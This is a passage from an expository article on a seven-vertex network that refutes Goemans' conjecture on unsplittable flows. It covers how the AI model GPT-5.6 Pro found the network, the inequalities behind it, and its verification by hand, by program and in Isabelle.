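The model's apparent counterexamples failed in the same way once it included all the hybrid paths. Hybrid paths had also been an obstacle in Cho and Wein's attempt at a proof.

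During the second and third rounds, repeated failures led the model to some theoretical results. It showed that the demands in a counterexample cannot all be equal, in any network. This was already known, because the theorem on whole-number flows covers equal demands. The model also worked out why one of its own designs, a "two-terminal anchor", had failed.

Ge and colleagues took these findings as hints, though not proof, that a counterexample needed several demands of different sizes and a conflict involving the whole network. After three rounds and almost four hours of reasoning, the model still had not found a counterexample.

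### The answer in the fourth round

The fourth round produced the network with seven vertices and nine arcs. Each of its three terminals has one free route and one *paid route*. The free routes overlap on a chain of three arcs that starts at the source, and every other arc ends at a terminal. This layout avoids the problem with hybrid paths because any path that leaves the chain goes directly to a terminal.

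This network is planar, although Rybin had asked about non-planar ones. It has no crossings when drawn with the chain on a straight line, two of the terminals above it and the third below.

The model described the demands and the flow with three unknowns, β, r and q. It needed only three because it treated two of the terminals alike. These two *end terminals* each have demand 1, and the *middle terminal* has a demand β of at most 1, so D = 1. The *share* of a terminal is the fraction of its demand that the fractional flow sends along the free route. Each end terminal has share r, and the middle terminal has share q.

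The aim is to make every two terminals a *blocked pair*, meaning that they cannot both use their free routes in an allowed routing. Take the middle terminal and one end terminal. On an arc where their free routes meet, the two deliveries contribute r + βq to the fractional load. If both travel whole along their free routes, they contribute 1 + β. The increase is larger than D = 1 when

β·(1 − q) > r.

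The free routes of the two end terminals meet on an arc that the free route of the middle terminal also uses. The fractional load there is 2r + βq, so an allowed routing can put at most 2r + βq + 1 on it. The two end deliveries together weigh 2, which is too much when

2r + βq < 1.

If both inequalities hold, each allowed routing uses at most one free route. In any weighted average of allowed routings, the three shares therefore add up to at most 1. The fractional flow is not such an average if its shares add up to more:

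2r + q > 1.

When all three inequalities hold, some choice of costs makes every allowed routing more expensive than the fractional flow. Rybin's network has β = 2/3, r = 1/3 and q = 2/5, and these values pass:

- β·(1 − q) = 2/3 · 3/5 = 6/15, which is more than r = 5/15.
- 2r + βq = 10/15 + 4/15 = 14/15, which is less than 1.
- 2r + q = 10/15 + 6/15 = 16/15, which is more than 1.

Each inequality holds with a margin of exactly 1/15. Multiplying the demands by 15 gives the published values of 15, 10 and 15, of which the fractional flow sends 5, 4 and 5 units along the free routes. These numbers can't be changed much. If β = 2/3 and r = 1/3, the share q must lie strictly between 1/3 and 1/2. For a demand of 10, the flow must therefore send more than 3⅓ units and fewer than 5 along the free route, and 4 is the only whole number in that range.

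The inequalities are also consistent with the older theorems. If all demands are equal, then β = 1, and blocking the two end terminals requires 2r + q < 1. This contradicts the requirement that the shares add up to more than 1. If β = 1/2, blocking the middle terminal and an end terminal requires (1 − q)/2 > r, which again gives 2r + q < 1. Each end demand is then twice the middle one, and Skutella's theorem on demands that divide one another had already settled this case.

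The model set the cost of the free routes to zero. It chose the prices on the paid routes so that sending a terminal's whole demand by a paid route costs the same for each terminal, which is 30 in the published network.

### What remains unknown about the search

Rybin also announced the result on LinkedIn, where the discussion soon turned to how the model had found the network. According to Ge and colleagues, people asked what was special about the network, what ideas the model had used to construct it, whether a deterministic procedure could have searched more efficiently, and why nobody had found such a small example earlier.

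The transcript contains the final network but doesn't show how the model chose it. Ge and colleagues consider it plausible that the failures gradually ruled out other designs, leaving this network among far fewer candidates. They present this as an interpretation because nothing in the public record directly connects the earlier findings to the seven-vertex graph.

The model also gave no reason for the pattern of costs. Ge and colleagues later proved that if some choice of costs turns a given flow on this network into a counterexample, costs in this pattern do too. A reader of the transcript also can't judge how carefully the model derived its three inequalities. It presented them as sufficient for a counterexample, and Ge and colleagues showed that they are also necessary when the two end terminals are alike.

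Ge and colleagues conclude that the search lay between blind enumeration and construction guided by theory. They consider the search for a network much closer to brute force and the choice of numbers more analytical. The evidence that the numbers were chosen analytically is strong, because the inequalities reduced the choice of demands and flow to three unknowns and covered every counterexample in the symmetric case.

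Brute force explains less of the choice of network. The model reported 7,626 tests, all of which failed, while there are more than two million ways to place forward arcs among just seven ordered vertices. The model therefore seems likely to have drawn some guidance from the earlier failures, but the public record would be the same if it had made a lucky guess.

Ge and colleagues were most impressed by how quickly the model moved from broad trial and error to a compact set of formulas. In their view, a human researcher could in principle carry out each step, but would find it much harder to try so many possibilities and persist through so many failures.

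Zucker compared the result with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had found that counterexample with Anthropic's model Fable and announced it three days before Rybin's post. Zucker described both counterexamples as a specific kind of breakthrough, in which the answer is concrete and easy to verify.

Rybin did not think the result meant that AI would soon make mathematicians superfluous, according to *A ChatGPT megcáfolhatott egy közel 30 éves matematikai sejtést*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. The article explains that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture, and that AI systems that can examine many possibilities over a long time are especially well suited to finding one.

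## The seven-vertex network and why every allowed routing costs at least 60

Rybin's network has a source s, three intermediate vertices u, v and w, and three terminals t₁, t₂ and t₃ with demands 15, 10 and 15. Terminals t₁ and t₃ are the end terminals of the previous section, and t₂ is the middle terminal. The largest demand is D = 15, so an allowed routing can put at most 15 units more on an arc than the fractional flow does. The table lists the nine arcs, with the loads and costs that Ge and colleagues give.

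| Arc | Fractional load | Highest allowed load | Cost per unit | Deliveries that can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s,u) | 24 | 39 | 0 | t₁, t₂, t₃ |
| (u,v) | 14 | 29 | 0 | t₁, t₂, t₃ |
| (v,w) | 9 | 24 | 0 | t₂, t₃ |
| (s,t₁) | 10 | 25 | 2 | t₁ |
| (v,t₁) | 5 | 20 | 0 | t₁ |
| (s,t₂) | 6 | 21 | 3 | t₂ |
| (w,t₂) | 4 | 19 | 0 | t₂ |
| (u,t₃) | 10 | 25 | 2 | t₃ |
| (w,t₃) | 5 | 20 | 0 | t₃ |

The arcs (s,u), (u,v) and (v,w), called the *backbone arcs*, form a chain from s to w. They are the only arcs that several deliveries can share. Each of the other six arcs leads from a vertex on the chain to a terminal.

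### Two routes to each terminal

The fractional flow divides each delivery between a free route and a paid route.

| Terminal | Free route | Amount | Paid route | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | s → u → v → t₁ | 5 | s → t₁ | 10 |
| t₂ | s → u → v → w → t₂ | 4 | s → t₂ | 6 |
| t₃ | s → u → v → w → t₃ | 5 | s → u → t₃ | 10 |

These six routes are the only ones. Only one arc enters each of u, v and w, so there is exactly one way to reach each from s. No arc leaves a terminal, so a route cannot pass through one terminal on its way to another. The last arc of a route therefore determines the whole route, and each terminal has two possible last arcs. Ramos and colleagues list all nine paths that start at s and contain at least one arc: these six, and one each to u, v and w.

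This layout rules out the hybrid paths that spoiled the model's earlier designs, and it means the arc loads determine how much of each delivery goes by each route. In other networks, the same loads can often be divided into paths in several ways, and some earlier attempts at a proof failed because of a poor division. Here there is only one division, so the conjecture can't be made to hold by choosing a better one.

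The loads on the backbone follow from the amounts in the table. Both routes to t₃ begin with (s,u), so that arc carries all 15 units of the third delivery:

- (s,u) carries 5 + 4 + 15 = 24.
- (u,v) carries 5 + 4 + 5 = 14.
- (v,w) carries 4 + 5 = 9.

Only the three arcs with a price contribute to the cost of the flow, which is

2·10 + 3·6 + 2·10 = 58.

If each arc has a capacity equal to its load, this flow has the lowest possible cost because it is the only fractional flow within those capacities. The two arcs into each terminal have room for exactly its demand, so any flow that respects the capacities has to fill both.

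Sending a whole delivery along its paid route costs 15·2 = 30 for t₁, 10·3 = 30 for t₂ and 15·2 = 30 for t₃, so an unsplittable routing costs 30 times the number of paid routes it uses. Goemans' conjecture requires an allowed routing that costs at most 58. Such a routing could use at most one paid route, so at least two of the three deliveries would have to take their free routes. To refute the conjecture, it is enough to show that no allowed routing sends two deliveries along their free routes.

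### Three blocked pairs

Only backbone arcs can be overloaded. Every other arc serves a single terminal, so it carries at most that terminal's demand. No demand exceeds 15, which is within the limit.

Suppose first that t₁ and t₂ both use their free routes. Both deliveries cross (s,u), and so does the delivery to t₃, whichever route it takes. The load is

15 + 10 + 15 = 40, where 39 is allowed.

If t₁ and t₃ both use their free routes, they meet on (u,v), where the load is at least

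15 + 15 = 30, where 29 is allowed.

If t₂ and t₃ both use their free routes, they meet on (v,w), with a load of

10 + 15 = 25, where 24 is allowed.

The remaining delivery cannot remove any of these overloads. The delivery to t₃ always adds 15 to (s,u). The overload on (u,v) occurs even when the delivery to t₂ takes its paid route and adds nothing there. The delivery to t₁ never crosses (v,w). An allowed routing therefore has at most one free route, so it has at least two paid routes and costs at least 60.

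Each of the three limits is exceeded by one unit, which is the margin of 1/15 in the model's three inequalities multiplied by the scale factor of 15. The change in loads from the fractional flow to an unsplittable routing shows how the same excess arises on three different arcs.

Take the delivery to t₁. The fractional flow sends 10 of its units by the paid route and 5 by the free one. If the whole delivery moves to the free route, the load rises by 10 on each backbone arc that the paid route avoids. If the whole delivery moves to the paid route, the load on those arcs falls by 5. For t₂ the rise is 6 and the fall is 4, and for t₃ they are 10 and 5 again. The paid route to t₁ avoids (s,u) and (u,v), the one to t₂ avoids all three backbone arcs, and the one to t₃ avoids (u,v) and (v,w). The changes are then

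- on (s,u), with t₁ and t₂ on free routes: 10 + 6 = 16;
- on (u,v), with t₁ and t₃ on free routes and t₂ on its paid route: 10 + 10 − 4 = 16;
- on (v,w), with t₂ and t₃ on free routes: 6 + 10 = 16.

An allowed routing can raise a load by at most 15.

These sums also explain the oddest feature of the network, which is that the paid route to t₃ begins on the backbone instead of going straight from the source. Suppose that the priced arc into t₃ started at s. When t₃ used its paid route, it would then take 5 units off (s,u), and the change on that arc with t₁ and t₂ on their free routes would be

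10 + 6 − 5 = 11.

That is within the limit, and the changes on the other two backbone arcs would also be small enough, so the routing would be allowed. It would use only one paid route and cost 30, far below 58, so the network would no longer be a counterexample. In the actual network, the delivery to t₃ cannot make room on (s,u) for the other two deliveries, which rules this out.

The arc (u,v) could not block t₁ and t₂. Their free routes share it too, but using the paid route to t₃ makes room there, and the change is again only 11. It also cannot block t₂ and t₃, because using the paid route to t₁ makes room on it. That pair must be blocked on (v,w), which the delivery to t₁ never reaches. Ge and colleagues describe the arrangement as staggered: the route choices for t₁ and t₂ affect the load on the first backbone arc, all three choices affect the second, and those for t₂ and t₃ affect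 the third, so each pair can conflict on a different arc.

### All eight routings

The table shows the load that each of the eight unsplittable routings puts on the backbone arcs. The headings give the highest allowed loads, and loads that exceed them are in bold.

| Free routes used by | (s,u), at most 39 | (u,v), at most 29 | (v,w), at most 24 | Cost | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 0 | 0 | 90 | yes |
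| t₁ | 30 | 15 | 0 | 60 | yes |
| t₂ | 25 | 10 | 10 | 60 | yes |
| t₃ | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 | yes |
| t₁ and t₂ | **40** | 25 | 10 | 30 | no |
| t₁ and t₃ | 30 | **30** | 15 | 30 | no |
| t₂ and t₃ | 25 | 25 | **25** | 30 | no |
| t₁, t₂ and t₃ | **40** | **40** | **25** | 0 | no |

The network has four allowed routings, consistent with the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem, which guarantees at least one. But the cheapest of them cost 60, about 3.4% more than the fractional flow, which costs 58.

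The averaging argument from the first section still applies to all eight routings. Choosing each route at random, with the fractional flow's amounts as the probabilities, gives an expected cost of exactly 58. The four forbidden routings have a combined probability of 13/45, and their low costs bring the average down. Without them, the average over the allowed routings, weighted in the same proportions, is 71.25.

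### Sixteen turns in fifteen days

Unlike in the three-shop example, no mixture of allowed routings matches the divided plan here, even if we change the weights in these random choices. A small timetable shows this.

Suppose that the same three deliveries go out every day for 15 days, each of them whole, and that the planner wants the average over the 15 days to match the fractional flow. The flow sends 5 of the 15 units for t₁ by the free route, a share of 1/3, so t₁ should use its free route on 5 days. The share of t₂ is 4/10, or 2/5, which makes 6 days. The share of t₃ is 1/3, which makes 5 days. Altogether the timetable needs

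5 + 6 + 5 = 16

turns on the free routes. An allowed routing provides at most one turn a day, so there are only 15.

Neither a longer timetable nor unequal weights would help, because the three shares add up to at most 1 in any weighted average of allowed routings, but to 16/15 in the fractional flow.

The missing turn accounts for the difference in cost. Paying for all three deliveries costs 90 a day, and each turn on a free route saves 30. Over 15 days, the fractional flow saves as much as 16 turns would, which is 480. Allowed routings save at most 15·30 = 450. The difference of 30, spread over 15 days, is 2 a day. As a formula, the daily cost of the fractional flow is

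30·(3 − 16/15) = 90 − 32 = 58,

while an allowed routing costs at least

30·(3 − 1) = 60.

A single forbidden day, on which two deliveries share the backbone, would close the gap. If one delivery uses its free route on each of the other 14 days, all 16 turns fit, and the average cost is (14·60 + 30)/15 = 58. The fractional flow is therefore very close to a mixture of allowed routings.

Every paid route costs 30 for the whole delivery, so the cost of a routing depends only on how many free routes it uses. For demands of 15, 10 and 15, the unit costs of 2, 3 and 2 are the smallest whole numbers that make the paid routes cost the same.

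The counterexample would fail if the three priced arcs had equal unit costs. If each cost 1 per unit, the fractional flow would cost 10 + 6 + 10 = 26, but the allowed routing in which only t₁ uses its free route would cost less, 10 + 15 = 25. A search that tried only equal costs would have missed the counterexample even if it had found the right network, demands and flow.

### The triangle of conflicts

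Five days after Rybin's announcement, Afrasyab connected the network to the theory of *stable sets*. A stable set in an undirected graph is a set of points with no edge between any two of them. Here the graph has one point for each terminal and an edge between the two terminals of each blocked pair, which makes it a triangle. Its stable sets are the empty set and the three single points, and they correspond exactly to the four allowed routings. In each routing, the terminals in the stable set take their free routes and the others take routes that have a cost.

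Finding a largest stable set is hard in general, and a common first step is to allow fractions. Each point i receives a number xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the numbers at the two ends of every edge may add up to at most 1. If all the numbers are 0 or 1, these conditions describe the stable sets exactly. With fractions, the total can exceed the size of the largest stable set. On a triangle, for example, each point can receive 1/2, because every edge then has a total of exactly 1. The three numbers add up to 3/2, but no stable set contains more than one point.

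To rule out such solutions, one has to add the condition

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1,

which *Persistency of Linear Programming Relaxations for the Stable Set Problem* (2019) calls the triangle inequality. Every stable set of the triangle satisfies it, and so does every weighted average of them.

The shares in Rybin's network conflict in the same way as the three halves, though less extremely. The shares of t₁ and t₂ add up to 11/15, those of t₁ and t₃ to 10/15, and those of t₂ and t₃ to 11/15. Each sum is below 1, so the timetable could fit any two of the deliveries without overlap, but not all three.

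The three shares can be plotted as a point in space. The eight routings are then the corners of a cube, with a coordinate of 1 for each free route and 0 for each paid one. The four allowed routings are the corner (0,0,0) and its three neighbours. Their weighted averages fill a tetrahedron with one slanting face, where the coordinates add up to 1. The fractional flow is the point (1/3, 2/5, 1/3), just beyond that face. With the published prices, every point on the slanting face costs 60, and the cost falls beyond it. The plane containing this face therefore separates the flow, which costs less than 60, from the allowed routings, which cost at least 60.

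Two deliveries in conflict could never have produced such a gap. Ge and colleagues prove that on this network the shares of a blocked pair always add up to less than 1, whatever the demands and the flow. Let the two demands be d and e, with d ≥ e, and let their shares be α and β. If the pair overloads an arc, then

d + e > αd + βe + D.

Since D is at least d, αd + βe < e. Replacing d with the smaller number e can only lower the left side, so (α + β)·e < e, which gives α + β < 1. The load limits therefore imply the conditions on pairs. A flow outside the set of mixtures must violate some other condition, such as the triangle inequality.

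The conditions on pairs are sufficient whenever a graph's points can be split into two groups with edges only between the groups. To prove this with the timetable, let each point in one group take its turn at the start of the period, and each point in the other group at the end. Neighbours are in different groups and their shares add up to at most 1, so their turns don't overlap. The points whose turn it is at any moment therefore form a stable set.

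Suppose t₁ and t₃ could use their free routes together and only the other two pairs were blocked. Then t₁ and t₃ could both take days 1 to 5, and t₂ could take days 10 to 15. The average would match the fractional flow, and the routing would cost only 30 on each of the first five days. The points of a triangle can't be divided into two groups this way, because two of the three must share a group and an edge connects them. No graph with fewer points has this property.

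## How the counterexample was checked

Anyone can repeat the previous section's argument with pencil and paper, but some of GPT-5.6 Pro's earlier networks also looked like counterexamples until it counted all their paths. A check of the final network has to rule out missed paths and several other mistakes. By November 2026, researchers had published three checks: a calculation by hand, a computer program and a formal proof.

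### How a false counterexample can arise

A check has to confirm that the fractional flow is valid, meaning that no amount is negative and the amounts sent to each terminal add up to its demand. Delivering too little makes the cost look lower than it should. Suppose the only road to a shop has a toll of 1 per tonne, and the shop has ordered 10 tonnes. A flow that brings only 9 tonnes costs 9, while the real delivery costs 10, so the conjecture wrongly seems to fail. In Rybin's network, one unit missing from a route that has a cost would lower the total by 2 or 3, enough to account for the whole gap between 58 and 60.

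The list of paths has to be complete, because a checker who misses a path can miss a low-cost routing. Suppose Rybin's network had a tenth arc, from s to w, that was free and carried none of the fractional flow. Its limit would be 0 + 15 = 15, just enough for the third delivery to go straight to w and on to t₃. The first two deliveries could then take their usual free routes. The backbone arcs would carry 25, 25 and 10 units, all within their limits, and the total cost would be zero. The larger network would not be a counterexample with this flow and these costs, but a checker who overlooked the new arc would still find a minimum cost of 60.

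Listing a path that doesn't exist is less dangerous. It only adds routings to rule out, so the conclusion still holds as long as the fractional flow does not use that path.

A check must also cover every allowed routing, but rounding can make a program wrongly reject one. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a program would report an overload on an arc that carries flows of 0.1 and 0.2 and has a limit of 0.3. The rejected routing may be the only one with a low enough cost.

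Finally, the example has to fit the conjecture as researchers state it. The theorem of Dinitz and colleagues keeps the overload strictly below D, while the usual form of Goemans' conjecture also allows an overload of exactly D. This difference can matter: for example, if the flow in Rybin's network sends 5 units of the second delivery along its free route instead of 4, the limits on the backbone arcs rise to 40, 30 and 25, and each pair of deliveries on free routes reaches one of these limits exactly.

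Under the strict rule, all three pairs stay blocked. The flow costs 55 and every permitted routing costs at least 60, so the gap is larger than in the published network. Under the usual rule, two deliveries can take their free routes and the cost falls to 30, so the altered example would refute only the sharper version of the conjecture.

Spare capacity can cause a similar problem. If the arc (s,u) had a capacity of 25 instead of 24, a rule based on capacities would allow 40 units on it. The deliveries to t₁ and t₂ could then both take their free routes, again at a total cost of 30. The network would still refute the version of the conjecture based on fractional loads, but not the version based on capacities.

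### By hand and by program

Ge and colleagues check the counterexample by hand in their November 2026 paper. They list the two paths to each terminal, add up the loads and the cost of the flow, and compare three loads with their limits. They do not prove that the list of paths is complete, but a reader can confirm it from the nine arcs, because only one arc enters each of u, v and w.

Afrasyab had already checked the network by computer in the note of 27 July, five days after Rybin's announcement. The program derives all six paths from the list of arcs and tries all eight routings. On an acyclic network, a program can find every path by starting at the source and following each outgoing arc in turn until no arcs are left. This also finds any hybrid paths that the designer missed. The program also confirms that the network is planar.

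The calculation uses exact fractions, which rules out rounding errors. It needs only a standard Python installation, and a single command runs all the checks. Afrasyab points out that the refutation therefore does not depend on the authority of the announcement.

A faulty checking program might accept every network, so Afrasyab's package includes tests on deliberately damaged examples. The note describes such tests for a larger network built on the same principle. When Afrasyab added a bypass, for instance, or removed one of the conflicts, the program rejected the result.

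### The proof in Isabelle

Ramos and colleagues published their formal proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of proofs written for Isabelle. The entry's web page is dated 22 July 2026, the day of Rybin's announcement, and the accompanying document is dated 7 August.

Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. A small core carries out every logical step, including those proposed by the automatic methods that search for proofs. A fault in one of these methods can therefore make a proof fail, but it cannot make Isabelle accept a false statement as a theorem.

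The proof begins with a general model of flows, which describes a routing problem by the routes open to each delivery, the demands, the capacities, the unit costs, and the arcs that each route uses. Loads and costs are sums over these data. In a valid fractional flow, the amounts are non-negative, each delivery uses only routes open to it, and no arc's load exceeds its capacity. The amounts for each delivery must also add up to its demand, which excludes flows that deliver too little.

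Ramos and colleagues then define when a routing satisfies the conjecture. Its load on each arc may exceed the fractional load by at most the largest demand, and it may cost no more than the flow. A second definition requires the excess to be less than the largest demand. A counterexample is a valid flow for which no routing meets the first, looser definition.

The network comes next, as a list of nine arcs, each with a start and an end. A path is any chain of arcs in which each arc begins where the previous one ends. A chain can have any length and can visit a vertex more than once, so the definition covers every possible route through the network.

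The proof finds all the paths by working backwards from the terminals. No arc leaves a terminal, so the only path that starts at one is the empty path. Three paths start at w: the empty path, one to t₂ and one to t₃. Adding the arcs into w, then v, then u gives five paths from v, seven from u and ten from s, including the empty path each time.

The theorem on paths follows from this list. A chain of arcs leads from s to a given terminal if and only if it is that terminal's free route or its paid route. The "only if" part rules out hybrid paths, and the "if" part confirms that all six routes exist, so the fractional flow uses only paths that are in the graph.

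Isabelle then checks that the amounts on the two routes to each terminal add up to the demands of 15, 10 and 15, that the largest demand is 15, and that the flow costs 58. Every load equals the capacity of its arc, so limits based on loads are the same as those based on capacities.

The central lemma concerns any routing that respects the limits on all nine arcs. Its proof needs only the three backbone arcs and expresses the load on each in terms of the free routes in use.

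Isabelle checks all eight combinations of routes and confirms that the limits on the three arcs can hold only if at least two deliveries take their paid routes. Another lemma shows that any routing costs 30 times its number of paid routes, so every allowed routing costs at least 60.

Ramos and colleagues do not prove that an allowed routing exists. They do not need to, because the conjecture would also be false if there were none. In any case, the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans theorem guarantees that one exists.

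The final theorems follow by contradiction, because a routing that satisfied the conjecture would have to cost at most 58 and at least 60. This refutes the usual version, which allows an overload of exactly D. It also refutes the strict version, because any routing that met the strict condition would also meet the looser one. A separate corollary gives the same minimum cost of 60 for limits based on capacities.

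### What Isabelle leaves to the reader

According to a note in the entry, AI helped with the "proof engineering", the work of writing a proof in a form that Isabelle can check. This does not weaken the result, because Isabelle checks every step by the same rules and rejects faulty ones, whoever wrote them.

An Isabelle user can openly get around these rules by leaving a gap in a proof with the command "sorry" or by adding an unproved statement as an axiom. The file *Dinitz_Garg_Goemans_Counterexample*, which contains the full proof, does neither. It builds only on Isabelle's standard library, which supplies the real numbers, and contains every definition it uses about flows and networks.

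Isabelle can't check whether these definitions match the problem Goemans had in mind. If the definition of load left out one of the deliveries, for example, Isabelle could still accept a correct proof about the wrong quantity. A reader therefore has to compare the definitions with the conjecture, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The definitions take up only a few pages.

Traub and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues, and Ge and colleagues all state the conjecture with an overload of at most D, measured against the fractional load. The looser definition in the Isabelle proof has the same condition and the same requirement on cost. A mistake in copying Rybin's numbers would have mattered less than one in the definitions, because the proof would still have refuted the conjecture, but with a slightly different network.

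The reader also has to combine two of the theorems. The final theorems concern three deliveries that each choose between two listed routes. In the general model, a route can be any set of arcs, even one that is not a path in a network, and the list can leave out some paths. Under such loose conditions, the statement corresponding to Goemans' conjecture is false for a much simpler reason.

Traub and colleagues gave an earlier example with a list of badly chosen paths, where every choice from the list overloads some arc by more than D, whatever the costs. This does not refute Goemans' conjecture, because the network also contains hybrid paths that are not on the list. A result about listed paths refutes the conjecture only if the list includes every path.

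The theorem on paths establishes that for Rybin's network. The entry does not combine it with the final theorems in a single statement about directed networks, but the remaining step is short. The six routes in the final theorems use the same arcs as the six paths in the theorem on paths, so every unsplittable routing of the network is one of the eight that the central lemma covers.

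## When this network refutes the conjecture and why it was hard to find

The checks establish that Rybin's network refutes the conjecture, but not which of its features matter or why such a small example took 26 years to find. Ge and colleagues studied both questions. They removed the three arcs that have a cost, then added arcs of the same kind back one at a time to find when a counterexample first becomes possible. They then worked out exactly which demands and flows produce a counterexample on the finished graph.

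### One path, then two

Without (s,t₁), (s,t₂) and (u,t₃), the network has only the three backbone arcs and one arc into each terminal. These form an *arborescence*, a directed tree with exactly one path from the source to each vertex. Any fractional flow must send each demand along a single path, so it is already an unsplittable routing. The loads and cost don't change, so the conjecture holds for all demands and costs.

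Ge and colleagues then add *shortcut arcs*, each of which gives a terminal a second path that leaves the backbone earlier than its tree path. The tree path to t₁ leaves the backbone at v, so a shortcut to t₁ can start at s or u. The tree paths to t₂ and t₃ leave at w, so their shortcuts can start at s, u or v. Each terminal gets at most one shortcut. As in Rybin's network, we call the tree path the free route and the path along the shortcut the paid route, although the costs may now be any non-negative numbers.

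With one shortcut, only one delivery has a choice of route, and the averaging argument for a single terminal shows that the network cannot refute the conjecture. With two shortcuts, there are four routings. Three are always allowed, because in each of them at most one delivery moves onto its free route, and that delivery adds at most its own demand to any arc.

The fourth routing sends both deliveries along their free routes. If it is allowed too, all four are, and choosing each route independently at random gives the fractional flow as a weighted average of allowed routings. If it isn't allowed, the two terminals are a blocked pair, and their shares α and β add up to less than 1, by the same short calculation as for Rybin's network. The average can then do without the fourth routing:

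- weight α for the routing in which only the first delivery uses its free route,
- weight β for the routing in which only the second does,
- weight 1 − α − β for the routing in which neither does.

Each delivery uses its free route with the correct total weight, so the flow is again an average of allowed routings. At least one of these routings therefore costs no more than the flow.

Rybin's own numbers show this at work. Take away the arc (u,t₃), so that the third delivery has to travel along the backbone. The first two still block each other, with 40 units on (s,u) where 39 are allowed. Their shares are 5/15 and 6/15, which leaves a weight of 4/15 for the routing in which both pay. With the published costs, the flow costs 38, and so does the average:

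(5/15)·30 + (6/15)·30 + (4/15)·60 = 38.

Two of these routings cost only 30, so this smaller network satisfies the conjecture.

### Why all three pairs have to be blocked

A third shortcut helps only if it results in all three pairs being blocked. If only one or two pairs are blocked, some terminal belongs to every blocked pair. As before, that terminal can take its turns at the end of the timetable and the other two can take theirs at the start, so every routing in the timetable is allowed.

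If no pair is blocked, the only routing that can still break a limit is the one that sends all three deliveries along their free routes. If it overloads an arc, the load on that arc must depend on the routes of all three deliveries, since otherwise the arc would already have blocked a pair. Moving everything to the free routes raises the load there by the total amount that the flow sends along paid routes, so this amount must exceed D. No demand exceeds D, so the three shares on paid routes add up to more than 1. The timetable can therefore schedule the paid turns one after another to cover the whole period, so that at least one delivery is always on its paid route and the overload never happens.

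In both cases the flow is an average of allowed routings, and no costs can turn it into a counterexample.

### Twelve places for three shortcuts

There are 2·3·3 = 18 ways to give each terminal a shortcut. Since t₂ and t₃ are attached to the same vertex of the tree, swapping them changes nothing, so only 12 placements are distinct. To compare them, Ge and colleagues record which deliveries' choices affect each backbone arc. A choice affects an arc if the free route uses the arc and the paid route avoids it. The delivery adds the same load to every other backbone arc whichever route it takes.

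In six of the placements, the shortcut to t₂ or t₃ starts at v. Suppose it is the shortcut to t₃. The choice for t₃ then affects only (v,w), which the delivery to t₁ never crosses. The deliveries to t₁ and t₃ therefore cannot conflict, so at most two pairs can be blocked.

In the other six placements, all three choices affect (u,v), and the choices for t₂ and t₃ affect (v,w). These placements differ only on the first backbone arc.

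| Shortcut to t₁ starts at | Shortcuts to t₂ and t₃ start at | Terminals whose choice affects (s,u) |
|---|---|---|
| s | s and s | t₁, t₂, t₃ |
| s | s and u (Rybin's network) | t₁, t₂ |
| s | u and u | t₁ |
| u | s and s | t₂, t₃ |
| u | s and u | t₂ |
| u | u and u | none |

Outside Rybin's row, (s,u) adds no new restriction. Where at most one choice affects it, its load cannot rise by more than D. Where all three choices affect it, or those for t₂ and t₃, it only repeats the restriction on (u,v) or (v,w). That leaves (u,v) as the one arc that can block t₁ with t₂ and also t₁ with t₃. Write a, b and c for the amounts that the flow sends along the free routes to t₁, t₂ and t₃. Blocking both pairs then requires

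d₁ + d₂ > a + b + c + D and d₁ + d₃ > a + b + c + D.

Because D is at least as large as every demand, a + b + c, the total carried on the free routes, has to be smaller than each of the three demands. The three shares therefore add up to less than 1. When all pairs are blocked, the timetable fails only if the shares add up to more than 1, so these five placements never give a counterexample.

The first row of the table is the variant described earlier, in which the priced arc into t₃ starts at the source. It failed with the published numbers, and this argument shows that it fails with any other numbers too.

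In Rybin's placement, t₁ and t₂ conflict on (s,u) whichever route t₃ takes. The condition for that pair therefore doesn't include c, and the free routes can carry more in total. In the published flow they carry 14 units, more than the smallest demand of 10.

The theorem covers one tree and one kind of extra arc, so it doesn't prove that Rybin's graph is the smallest possible or that graphs of other shapes satisfy the conjecture.

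### The exact conditions

On Rybin's graph, Ge and colleagues prove that some choice of costs gives a counterexample if and only if the demands and the flow satisfy four inequalities:

- d₁ + d₂ > a + b + D,
- d₁ + d₃ > a + b + c + D,
- d₂ + d₃ > b + c + D,
- a/d₁ + b/d₂ + c/d₃ > 1.

The first three conditions mean that the pairs are blocked on (s,u), (u,v) and (v,w). On (s,u), for instance, the flow puts a + b + d₃ units, while the free routes to t₁ and t₂ put d₁ + d₂ + d₃. The d₃ cancels because the third delivery crosses (s,u) on either route. The free routes to t₁ and t₂ also share (u,v), but overloading that arc would require exceeding the larger sum a + b + c + D, so it is never overloaded unless (s,u) is too. The same holds for t₂ and t₃, which share all three backbone arcs.

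To see that the conditions suffice, make the free routes cost nothing and set the other costs so that each paid route costs the same amount K for the terminal's whole demand. With all pairs blocked, an allowed routing uses at least two paid routes and costs at least 2K. The fractional flow costs

K·(3 − a/d₁ − b/d₂ − c/d₃),

and by the last inequality this is less than 2K.

These conditions are also necessary. If one of the first three fails, some pair is not blocked, so by the arguments above the flow is an average of allowed routings. If all three hold but the shares add up to at most 1, the timetable works with one free route at a time, and the flow is again an average of allowed routings. In both cases, some allowed routing is no more expensive than the flow, whatever the costs are.

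Since equal prices for the three paid routes work whenever any costs do, a search on this graph never has to vary the prices.

For Rybin's network, the inequalities are 25 > 24, 30 > 29, 25 > 24 and 16/15 > 1. With the demands kept at 15, 10 and 15 and whole-number flows, there are 16·11·16 = 2,816 ways to choose a, b and c, but only four satisfy the conditions: (5,4,5), (4,5,4), (5,3,6) and (6,3,5). Rybin's is the first and has the widest gap. At the published prices, it costs 58 and the other three cost 59, while the cheapest allowed routing costs 60.

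### Which demands can work

The flow can also be taken out of the conditions, which leaves a test for the demands alone. Let D, M and S be the largest, middle and smallest demand, and let ρ = S/D. A suitable flow exists exactly when the smallest demand belongs to t₂ and

1/2 < ρ < 1 and M/D > ρ²/(3ρ − ρ² − 1).

The requirement on t₂ follows partly from the condition for the pair t₁ and t₃. If the middle demand were at t₂, then t₁ and t₃ would have demands D and S, and their condition would become S > a + b + c. The free routes would again carry less than one smallest delivery, and the shares would add up to less than 1. A similar calculation, which also uses the condition for t₂ and t₃, rules out the largest demand at t₂.

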